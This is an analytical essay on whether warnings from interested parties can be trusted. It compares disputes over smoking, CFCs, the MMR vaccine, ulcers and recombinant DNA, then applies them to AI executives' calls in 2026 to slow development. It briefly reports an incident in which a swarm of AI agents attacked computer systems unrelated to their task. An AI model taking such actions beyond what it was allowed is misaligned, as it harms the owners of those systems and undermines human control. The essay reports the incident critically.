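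With so many possible causes, nobody can say how much the money mattered. It may not have mattered at all, if the industry chose him because he already held these opinions. His confidence was certainly a bad guide. In July 1957 he wrote of his fellow statisticians that "None think that the matter is already settled." Earlier that year, a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute had declared the case proved "beyond a reasonable doubt".

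### CFCs and the ozone layer

In the early 1970s, most refrigerators and many spray cans contained gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. They are not poisonous and hardly react with anything, so they seemed ideal. James Lovelock, the British scientist who first detected them throughout the atmosphere, wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard, a remark he later regretted.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, pointed out in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons were so stable that they would eventually drift up into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which blocks much of the radiation that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland had calculated this from laboratory data, before anyone had observed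 any loss of ozone.

The makers of CFCs, of which DuPont was the largest, had an obvious stake in denying that the chemicals damaged the ozone layer. The industry arranged an American tour for Richard Scorer, a British professor who dismissed the theory as a scare. An aerosol trade magazine printed the suggestion that the KGB was behind the criticism of CFCs. Rowland wasn't a Soviet agent, and he had little to gain from the warning except attention. He later said that for years afterwards very few chemistry departments invited him to speak.

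DuPont also made a conditional promise, as AI companies have. In 1975, its chairman, Irving Shapiro, said in full-page newspaper advertisements that the company was prepared to stop making the chemicals if "reputable evidence" showed that they harmed health by depleting the ozone layer. The company didn't say what would count as reputable evidence or who would decide.

For about ten years, both sides could cite evidence for their view. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. Its estimate rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984, as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but around 1980 DuPont largely gave up its search for substitutes. One would expect this either from a company that had never meant to keep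 its promise or from an honest one that thought the danger was shrinking.

Measurements ended the scientific dispute. In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the amount of ozone over their station each October had fallen by more than a third since the mid-1970s. None of the models had predicted anything like it. In August and September 1987, an American team flew instruments into the hole on a converted spy plane and found that where chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction, rose steeply, ozone fell just as steeply. While the flights were still going on, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

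On March 4, 1988, DuPont's new chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three US senators to keep the company's promise, saying that the science didn't show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a panel of more than a hundred scientists led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, by between 1.7% and 3% since 1969. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

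DuPont's timing fits a company that kept its word, since it acted within days once someone met the standard of evidence it had set, but it also fits a company that saw its market shrinking. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, the treaty was going to restrict them anyway, and DuPont was better placed than most of its competitors to sell substitutes. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe stress these commercial motives in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), their study of DuPont's strategy. Both explanations may be true, but either way the promise had little effect on what DuPont did during the thirteen years in which the company itself judged whether the evidence was good enough.

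### The MMR vaccine and autism

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, published a paper in *The Lancet* with twelve colleagues. It described twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, most of them autistic. The parents of eight said the symptoms had begun soon after the child's measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccination. The paper said it hadn't proved a link, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately until there was more research.

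Twelve children are very weak evidence, whoever describes them. Suppose that 500,000 children a year get the vaccine at around the age when parents first notice autism, and that 1 in 500 will turn out to be autistic. That makes 1,000 children. If their parents first notice something at a random point over two years, about 40 of them will do so in the month after the injection by pure chance. A doctor who is known to be interested in such cases could easily collect twelve of them. (The figures are only illustrative.)

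Wakefield appealed to people because he took distressed parents seriously when other doctors didn't, and he seemed to be risking his career for them. The people who reassured the public had an obvious stake, because the government ran the vaccination program. They also had a bad record. Until March 1996, British ministers had told people that beef from herds with mad cow disease was safe, and then they had to admit that it had probably killed people, so the public had reason to distrust them. In late 2001, the prime minister, Tony Blair, refused to tell journalists whether his baby son had had the vaccine, and many people concluded that he had something to hide. Even a clear answer would only have shown what Blair believed about the vaccine's safety.

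Better evidence was already arriving in 2002, when Danish researchers published a study of all 537,303 children born in Denmark between 1991 and 1998. After adjusting for other differences, they found that vaccinated children were 0.92 times as likely to have autism as unvaccinated ones, not a meaningful difference. A second Danish study, in 2019, followed 657,461 children and found almost the same figure, 0.93.

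In February 2004, six years after the paper came out, the journalist Brian Deer reported in *The Sunday Times* that Wakefield had been working for a lawyer who was preparing to sue the vaccine's makers. Some of the children in the paper were involved in the lawsuit. Deer later found that Wakefield had earned more than £430,000 from the litigation, and that he had applied for a patent on a possible rival measles vaccine nine months before the paper came out. Ten of the paper's thirteen authors withdrew its interpretation. In 2010 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found Wakefield guilty of dishonesty and serious misconduct and struck him off the register. *The Lancet* retracted the paper the same year, and in 2011 the *British Medical Journal* called it a fraud.

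Wakefield may have been sincere about the vaccine itself. He denies any wrongdoing, and he has kept campaigning for decades after it stopped helping his medical career. People can misreport evidence for a conclusion they believe. Suspicion also went too far in the case of his senior colleague John Walker-Smith. The council struck him off as well, but in 2012 the High Court overturned that decision because the panel's reasoning was inadequate.

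MMR vaccination among English two-year-olds fell from 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. In this case, wrongly trusting someone who raised an alarm did the same damage as wrongly distrusting the people who reassured the public.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

Doctors in the early 1980s thought that ulcers came from too much stomach acid, often because of stress. They prescribed drugs that reduced the acid. The drugs worked, but most patients' ulcers returned after they stopped taking them, so many people took them for years. One of the drugs, Tagamet, became the first medicine to sell more than a billion dollars' worth in a year.

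Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, found a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in samples from patients' stomachs. They reported in *The Lancet* in June 1984 that all 13 of their patients with ulcers in the duodenum, just below the stomach, had the bacterium. If it caused the ulcers, a short course of antibiotics might cure them permanently.

In the popular version of the story, greedy drug companies and arrogant specialists suppressed the discovery. Some people did have a stake in the old treatment, including specialists who made their living from returning patients. The Australian society of gastroenterologists also turned down Marshall's first report for its 1983 meeting, though it accepted 56 of 67 submissions.

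But the doubters had decent reasons. Textbooks taught that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid, and in 1954 an American doctor had looked for them in samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none. Many healthy people turned out to carry the bacterium, so it might be harmless. It might also grow well in stomachs that were already damaged. Fisher had raised a similar objection about smoking, that an early stage of cancer might make people want to smoke. The physician Kimball Atwood argued in the *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004 that the profession had treated Marshall's idea as an interesting hypothesis and tested it about as quickly as anyone could expect, and that it hadn't persecuted him.

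Marshall was brash and impatient, which didn't help him. In 1984 he drank a culture of the bacteria, and within days he felt sick and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach. He had risked his own health, so nobody could doubt afterwards that he meant what he said. The experiment also showed that the bacteria could inflame a healthy stomach. But he didn't get an ulcer, so skeptics could reasonably say he hadn't proved that the bacteria caused ulcers.

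Clinical trials proved the theory. David Graham, an American specialist who had doubted it at first, compared patients who took only an acid-reducing drug with patients who also took antibiotics and bismuth. In 1992 he and his colleagues reported that duodenal ulcers had come back within a year in 95% of the first group and 12% of the second. In February 1994 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the bacterium. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

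For ten years, patients lived with ulcers that a few weeks of pills could have cured. Still, it's hard to see how judging anyone's character would have shortened the delay. Most of the doubters were honest, and a doctor who believed every brash young researcher with a theory would have harmed many patients.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumors in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

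In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers worldwide to postpone the riskiest experiments of this kind. Several of the eleven were holding back their own work, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the key technique. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the research could restart under safety rules, with stricter rules for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

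Like the sales director's warning in the earlier calculation, the letter went against its writers' own interests. They had promising experiments to do and rivals who might do them first. Some critics still said that the scientists were making rules for themselves to keep politicians and the public out. Other biologists thought the signers enjoyed the drama. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter, soon decided that it had been a mistake and said so loudly.

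The fears were sincere but proved much larger than the danger. Researchers found that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In 1979 a team at the National Institutes of Health reported an experiment close to the accident people had imagined. They had put the complete DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, and the mice didn't catch the virus. The institutes relaxed their rules in stages from 1979, and this kind of research has caused no known epidemic since.

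By then the scientists' stakes had changed. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, months after the letter, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argues that commercial and political pressure had a lot to do with relaxing the rules, and that the evidence for relaxing them was thinner than scientists claimed. She may be right about their motives, but those motives don't change the results of the experiments, and the long record since then doesn't depend on anyone's word.

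The warning about recombinant DNA held back research fairly little. The strictest part of the pause lasted about seven months, though some research on tumor viruses waited for several years. But the scientists at Asilomar considered only accidents and set aside the possibility that somebody would use the technique to make weapons. The Soviet Union was starting a secret program to do that at about the same time, so it would be wrong to conclude that the technology had no dangers.

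### Comparing the five

| Dispute | Main speakers and their stakes | Who faced charges of insincerity, and were the charges right? | What misplaced trust or suspicion cost | What settled the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | Tobacco companies (sales); doctors (reputation); Fisher (consulting fees, his own smoking) | Doctors: mostly wrong. Companies: right. Fisher: probably wrong | Decades of denial; an unknown number of smokers who might have quit | Studies of patients and of large populations, by 1964 at the latest |
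| CFCs and ozone | DuPont and other makers (sales, later substitutes); Rowland and Molina (reputation) | Rowland: wrong. DuPont: unclear | Years of extra CFC production | Antarctic measurements, 1985–87 |
| MMR and autism | Wakefield (hidden legal fees, a patent application); government (its vaccination program) | Government: wrong about the vaccine. Wakefield: right about his conduct, unclear about his beliefs | Lower vaccination, more measles | Studies of whole populations, from 1999 on |
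| Bacteria and ulcers | Specialists and drug companies (existing treatment); Marshall and Warren (reputation) | Specialists: mostly wrong | Some years of avoidable ulcers | Trials of antibiotics, 1988–93 |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists (their own research, later patents and companies) | Biologists: mostly wrong about the warning, disputed about the later reassurance | Delayed research | Risk experiments in the late 1970s, then long experience |

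In these cases, stakes were a better guide than manner to who was misrepresenting the evidence. The clearest distortions came from the tobacco companies and Wakefield, who both had a lot of money at stake. Yet the tobacco companies' Frank Statement was modest and polite, and Wakefield was kind to parents, while Marshall, who was right, annoyed people.

Stakes were a much worse guide to who was *wrong*. The ulcer specialists were wrong mainly because they held a reasonable theory that happened to be false. Berg and his colleagues erred against their own interests. The British government had a stake in the MMR vaccine and was right about it. A listener also can only use a stake she knows about, and Wakefield's took six years to come out. So the general claim fails, and only a narrower one holds, that evidence may well be distorted when its only source is someone with a large stake.

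The reassurances from the tobacco and CFC industries were wrong, and so were the warnings from Wakefield and the DNA scientists. People who warn of danger are therefore neither always brave truth-tellers nor always cranks, but these cases don't establish whether wrong warnings or wrong reassurances are more common.

Independent evidence did more than judgments of character to settle the facts in all five disputes. The order of events shows this best. Scientists agreed that smoking caused cancer about thirty years before the industry's documents became public, and the first large Danish study came out more than a year before anyone exposed Wakefield's legal work. Scientists settled the chemistry in the DuPont dispute even though nobody has fully established whether the company was sincere.

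Exposing people may affect public belief more than publishing evidence does, though. MMR vaccination in England kept falling after the Danish study of half a million children came out in 2002. It began to recover after 2004, when Wakefield's funding became public. Other things changed in those years too, so the newspaper stories may not have caused the recovery, but quite possibly many parents who would never read the study cared a great deal that a doctor had hidden a payment.

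### Why AI may be different

Five cases are few, and hindsight affected the choice of all of them. People remember the tobacco industry because its documents were shocking. If 100 companies with a stake reassured the public and 90 of them were honest and correct, historians would mostly write about the other ten, and readers would conclude that reassuring companies usually lie. The same goes for false alarms, since a warning that everybody quickly forgot makes a poor story. A fair test would start with a list of disputes drawn up before anyone knew how they would end.

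The sample also includes only settled cases. That favors questions on which researchers could collect a lot of data, and makes independent evidence look more powerful than it is in general. In a dispute that has lasted a century without good data, people may have had no better evidence than each other's character. The Lyme disease dispute is still partly like that.

People can find a precedent for whatever they already believe about AI, but the comparisons are often weak. Critics of AI companies compare them to tobacco companies, which denied that their product was dangerous, whereas some AI companies say that theirs is and may profit from saying so. People who think the danger is exaggerated can cite recombinant DNA, where leading experts also warned about their own work and were mistaken. But AI systems become more capable every few months, unlike the weakened gut bacterium used in that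 research. Precedents can help people decide what to check, such as whether a company's private documents match its public statements, but people can't infer the results from them.

The most serious difference is that the worst outcomes of AI would leave no one to count the dead. Doctors established that smoking kills by comparing large numbers of deaths among smokers and nonsmokers. If people waited for that kind of proof about AI, they would never act in time. During the ozone dispute, Rowland asked what use it was to have a science good enough to make predictions if people only stood around waiting for them to come true.

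In this respect, the ozone dispute is more encouraging than the smoking dispute. Scientists could measure chlorine and ozone years before most of the harm would have happened, so they didn't need to count skin cancers. Researchers can similarly test whether AI models deceive people or get around their controls before any model can do great damage. But people disagree about how well such tests predict a catastrophe, whereas hardly anyone doubted that losing the ozone layer would be bad.

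People shouldn't necessarily act on a warning just because it can't wait for proof. Postponing a few experiments for seven months did little harm, and the danger turned out to be small. Refusing the MMR vaccine also seemed like a harmless precaution, but it brought measles back. Before anyone could prove who was right, people could have usefully asked what they would lose by taking the precaution if the warning was false. In 1998 parents could have learned the answer from any doctor who remembered measles. In the AI dispute, people disagree about this as well as about the risk. Some expect a pause to do little harm, and others expect it to delay cures for millions.

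## Are warnings from AI companies sincere, and does it matter?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said their industry was moving dangerously fast and should slow down. Many people thought the executives really wanted publicity, a change of subject, or rules that would keep competitors out. Critics often treat these suspicions as one, but evidence against one of them may not count against the others.

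### The quarrel of autumn 2026

Employees spoke up before their bosses did. In July, 1,171 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and so progress faster than anyone could control. They said no company could safely slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down.

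On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He thought that executives, if anything, toned down their fears for the press and sounded more frightened in private. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

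A few days later Anthropic's chief executive published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei proposed three steps:

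1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with much the same access as employees, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

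Dario Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs the rival SpaceXAI, also supported the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Critics noticed that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

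### Advertising, distraction and capture

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks AI companies' warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". The companies need huge sums for a business that hasn't yet proved itself, so they have to persuade investors and customers that their product is extraordinarily powerful. Warning that it could end civilization suggests that it can also handle everyday tasks. Serazio allows that the risks may be real as well.

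Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism of a technology that also feeds the hype about it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but he objects that the companies use the danger as a reason to build more AI, arguing that if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. Marx (2026) is blunter about motive in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, whose full title gives the companies' reason as money. Marx thinks that tales of rogue AI attract the press and impress investors, while the greater threat is environmental.

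The distraction charge is that the public and politicians neglect AI's existing harms while they worry about extinction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, does not guess whether the executives believe their warnings. She says talk of extinction is convenient for them either way, because it lets them avoid addressing those harms. She also finds the timing suspicious, since the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms.

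David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accuses AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning control over the rules meant to restrain them. He has told them to slow down if they want to, but to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants to discipline the industry through product liability, which would make companies pay for the damage they do, and that he opposes having the government approve models.

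Serazio, Seymour and Lennard make arguments that would hold even if every executive were sincere. Marx's title and Sacks's talk of a bid for capture attribute a purpose to the companies, though not necessarily a lie.

### Are people outside the companies less worried?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in October that all of these stories were "clearly false". He gave three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the executives said the same things before they had companies, and a plot like this would be incredibly dumb.

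For the first, he cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at big AI conferences. Most were academics with no company job. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Even if everyone else had answered zero on the risk question, the average would have been at least 5%.

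Academics' concern about extinction from AI is good evidence against the idea that AI companies made up the fear to sell their products. If they had, one would expect academics, who mostly don't own shares in the companies, to find it ridiculous. Two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning have also become campaigners. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Yoshua Bengio began campaigning the same year.

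Alexander gives no matching figure for company staff, so the survey doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. Seymour reports that Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. The survey question, as Alexander describes it, has no ten-year limit, so a researcher who expected disaster in 2080 could have given the same number. Some insiders may well expect disaster much sooner than most academics.

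Academics who study AI may not be fully independent even if they don't work for an AI company. They read the same news as everyone else, including the companies' announcements, and many have friends or former students at the companies. They also have a mild interest in thinking that their subject is important. People who are frightened by the topic may be more willing to answer a survey about it, but so may people who are annoyed by it.

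Presenting a paper at a conference shows that someone can do AI research, but not that they can forecast the end of the world. The survey is therefore much better evidence about where the fear came from than about how large the danger is.

### What Amodei said before he had a company

Alexander's second reason is stronger, at least for Amodei. He points to a 62-page record of a conversation on October 27, 2013, in which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others debated strategy for dealing with superintelligent AI. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry, so he wasn't promoting a share sale thirteen years later.

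In a 2017 podcast interview, when Amodei was an employee of OpenAI, he worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and he hoped for the remedy that critics find suspicious, cooperation between the companies. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley suggested to executives that OpenAI could build a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

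So coordinating with rivals wasn't an idea Amodei invented in 2026 to protect Anthropic's lead. The story about Hedley would be hard to explain if Amodei had seen safety only as a way to make money, because his colleague complained that the plan wouldn't make any.

People can still put an old belief to commercial use. Someone who has always loved dogs can open a kennel and charge unfair prices. Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they thought careful people should be leading AI development. Its business has depended on that belief from the beginning, so they have a reason to hold on to it.

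Amodei's view about slowing down has changed, too. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for one, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable. The change in models is a sensible reason to change his mind. But Anthropic was a much smaller company in 2023, and by September 2026 it was ahead. A cynic would expect a company to start favoring a slowdown at about the time it took the lead.

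The change doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because the models improved and Anthropic overtook its rivals over the same period. Altman and Musk supported the plan even though their companies were behind. This is slight evidence that the plan didn't simply lock in Anthropic's lead, since that would have given them good reason to object. All three companies might still gain at the expense of those further back.

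An executive's sincerity also has to be judged from that executive's own record. Musk has said for years that AI could make humanity extinct, but that is no evidence about whether Altman means what he says.

### Would it be a foolish plot?

Alexander's third reason is that trying to sell AI by saying it might kill everyone would be very stupid. The argument has some merit, because companies don't usually advertise by describing how their products could kill people, or pay for advertising that they have to warn investors about. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, and news reports said that Anthropic's filing for its share sale would list a backlash against AI as a business risk.

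Tobacco executives were franker about the dangers of smoking in their memos than on television. If AI companies' warnings were a sales technique, their executives should likewise be franker in private, and so sound calmer there than in public. Coxon says the AI executives he heard sounded more worried in private. He is only one witness, and nobody has published the equivalent of the tobacco documents, but private statements are the right kind of evidence to look for.

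However, Anthropic went on to hold a record share sale in November, so the warnings evidently didn't frighten off investors. The sale doesn't show that the warnings helped, since a company with fast-growing revenue might have done just as well without them. Researchers could test this by showing a company's pitch to two randomly chosen groups of investors or business customers, with a warning about extinction for only one group, and comparing how much money each offered. Until someone does, Serazio's claim that the warnings work as advertising is plausible but unproven.

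More importantly, Alexander's argument that a plot would be stupid rebuts only the crude charge that the warnings are a deliberate plot. That charge is common enough to deserve an answer, but Serazio says "intentional or not", and a warning can attract investors even if the person giving it would be horrified to learn this.

We learn little about the danger itself from that version. Seymour realizes this and argues separately that the danger is a fantasy. He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers talk about its goals because doing so helps them predict its behavior in the conditions they have tested. They then mistake those goals for real causes that could produce new goals, such as a wish to survive.

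Seymour has a point that behavior in tests may not carry over to very different conditions. But if describing a system as having goals helps predict what it will do, whether those goals are real hardly matters to the people it harms. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets unrelated to their task, and anyone whose computers they broke into would have the same damage to repair whether or not the agents had real goals.

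### What resignations add

Warnings from people who leave AI companies to criticize them are hard to explain as advertising. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He reportedly thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone. Alexander says Coxon also likely gave up millions. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, later spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level.

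Such sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, and the strength of that evidence depends on what people expected to lose when they acted. If Kokotajlo thought refusing to sign would cost him $2 million, his refusal showed conviction even if he kept the money in the end.

An advertisement for Anthropic wouldn't normally say that Anthropic is behaving irresponsibly. As Seymour would say, Coxon's thread might still help the whole industry by making AI sound powerful, but it is an odd way for one company to attract customers.

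Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", Hallas reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). The columnist Erick Erickson tries to support the idea in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He says that *The Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that the first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people running groups that get money through a fund linked to Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, which is a good reason to check its facts before repeating them.

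Even if the details are right, they show only that Coxon planned his announcement and that people who already agreed with him passed it on. Anyone who wants the public to hear a warning does this, because a whistleblower with no sympathizers who talked to no journalists would go unheard. To show that the resignation was staged for Anthropic's benefit, Sacks would need evidence that someone at the company, or acting for it, encouraged Coxon to resign.

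Resignations are still a biased sample of staff opinion. A researcher who decides that the danger is exaggerated has no reason to quit in protest, and it wouldn't make headlines if she did. Alexander says that dozens of others have left to raise the alarm, but the companies employ thousands of people, so the number of resignations can't show what the typical employee thinks. The July statement is slightly better evidence, since its signers mostly kept their jobs and shares, but they signed a mild request rather than a prediction of doom.

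### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

None of this rebuts Lennard's charge, because sincere warnings can distract people just as fake ones can. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

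Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, or how much they would matter. The third experiment asked for all three ratings.

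People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated it as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 difference wasn't statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi had corrected for the number of effects they were testing. If fear of extinction crowded out other worries, the ratings for present harms should have been lower than the control group's.

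The second experiment had one contrary result. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. Its participants also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

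We can reasonably conclude that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. The paper's title claims more. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Lennard could accept every number in the study, because the experiments didn't measure news coverage, research grants or legislators' time. People can rate two dangers separately and worry about both, but a newspaper's front page has limited space, and a Senate committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend it on data centers. The experiments also tested the effect of only a few minutes' reading, whereas the public has heard about AI and extinction for years.

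That long exposure also offers a rough test of whether the warnings distract people from AI's present harms. In 2023, as Lennard recalls, the heads of the main AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After three years of such warnings, Lennard describes opposition to AI's present harms as growing across the political spectrum. If the warnings were a powerful distraction, that opposition should have weakened. It might have grown faster without them, so this proves little, but it suggests that they are not a very effective distraction. Better evidence would come from comparing what legislatures and newspapers did about present harms before and after a burst of publicity about extinction.

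The executives may still find the subject convenient, and that is a fair complaint about them. But Lennard's argument mostly establishes this convenience, which is different from harm to the public.

### Who would gain from the rules?

The charge of regulatory capture has the clearest mechanism. Suppose, for illustration, that every company building advanced AI must pay $20 million a year for audits. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a newcomer with $40 million would spend half. As Erickson argues, audits are a fixed cost that big companies can easily absorb, while liability grows with the harm a product does. He finds it telling that Amodei asks for audits but doesn't mention liability.

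How much this matters depends on whom the rules cover. Amodei's proposals are for companies at the frontier, so a startup making an app with somebody else's model might pay nothing. The cost would fall on companies trying to join the leaders, which would still benefit the leaders. Liability wouldn't do much to deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it, because it can't pay more than it has. Nor would it do much to deter one that would leave nobody to sue.

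AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a lawsuit claiming that the four companies have already made an illegal agreement, which could harm their paying subscribers.

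It is hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel by looking at who wants it. Suppose two companies each spend $50 billion a year trying to overtake each other. If both cut this to $30 billion, neither falls behind and each saves $20 billion. Two greedy companies would like that deal, and so would two frightened ones that wanted to slow down but didn't dare do it alone. The terms of the deal are better evidence of their motives than their enthusiasm for it. Frightened companies should be willing to let outsiders set the limits, keep prices out of the discussion, and accept limits that burden the leader most. A cartel would resist all three.

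In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates judged it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

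Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting burdensome rules that only big companies can survive, but safety advocates complained that the bill's rules weren't burdensome enough, and a weak law doesn't keep many rivals out. The bill still fits his theory in one way, because a weak law suits a company that would like to write its own restrictions, which is also regulatory capture.

It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's September warning about a swarm taking over the internet within a year. A court could easily decide that a danger so uncertain and so far off was not "imminent", and then the government would have to wait. Perhaps Anthropic thought that Congress wouldn't pass anything stronger. That is a respectable reason for a weak bill and consistent with sincerity, but a company that simply preferred a weak bill would give the same reason.

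Amodei went further in a second essay on November 30, proposing compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Sacks called this regulatory capture too. If he applies the label both to an approval system and to whatever a company proposes instead, it no longer helps anyone decide which rules to oppose. The better test is to compare each bill with the essays, clause by clause, and see which of the proposed powers it includes.

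Sacks has a stake too, since investors generally do well when nobody needs permission to launch a product, but that doesn't refute the argument about fixed costs.

### From sincerity to power

Dave Karpf, who has long dissected essays by technology executives, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that he believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says. He won't say the same of Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei's sincerity doesn't help much, because Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern and was "not worried enough to delay going public".

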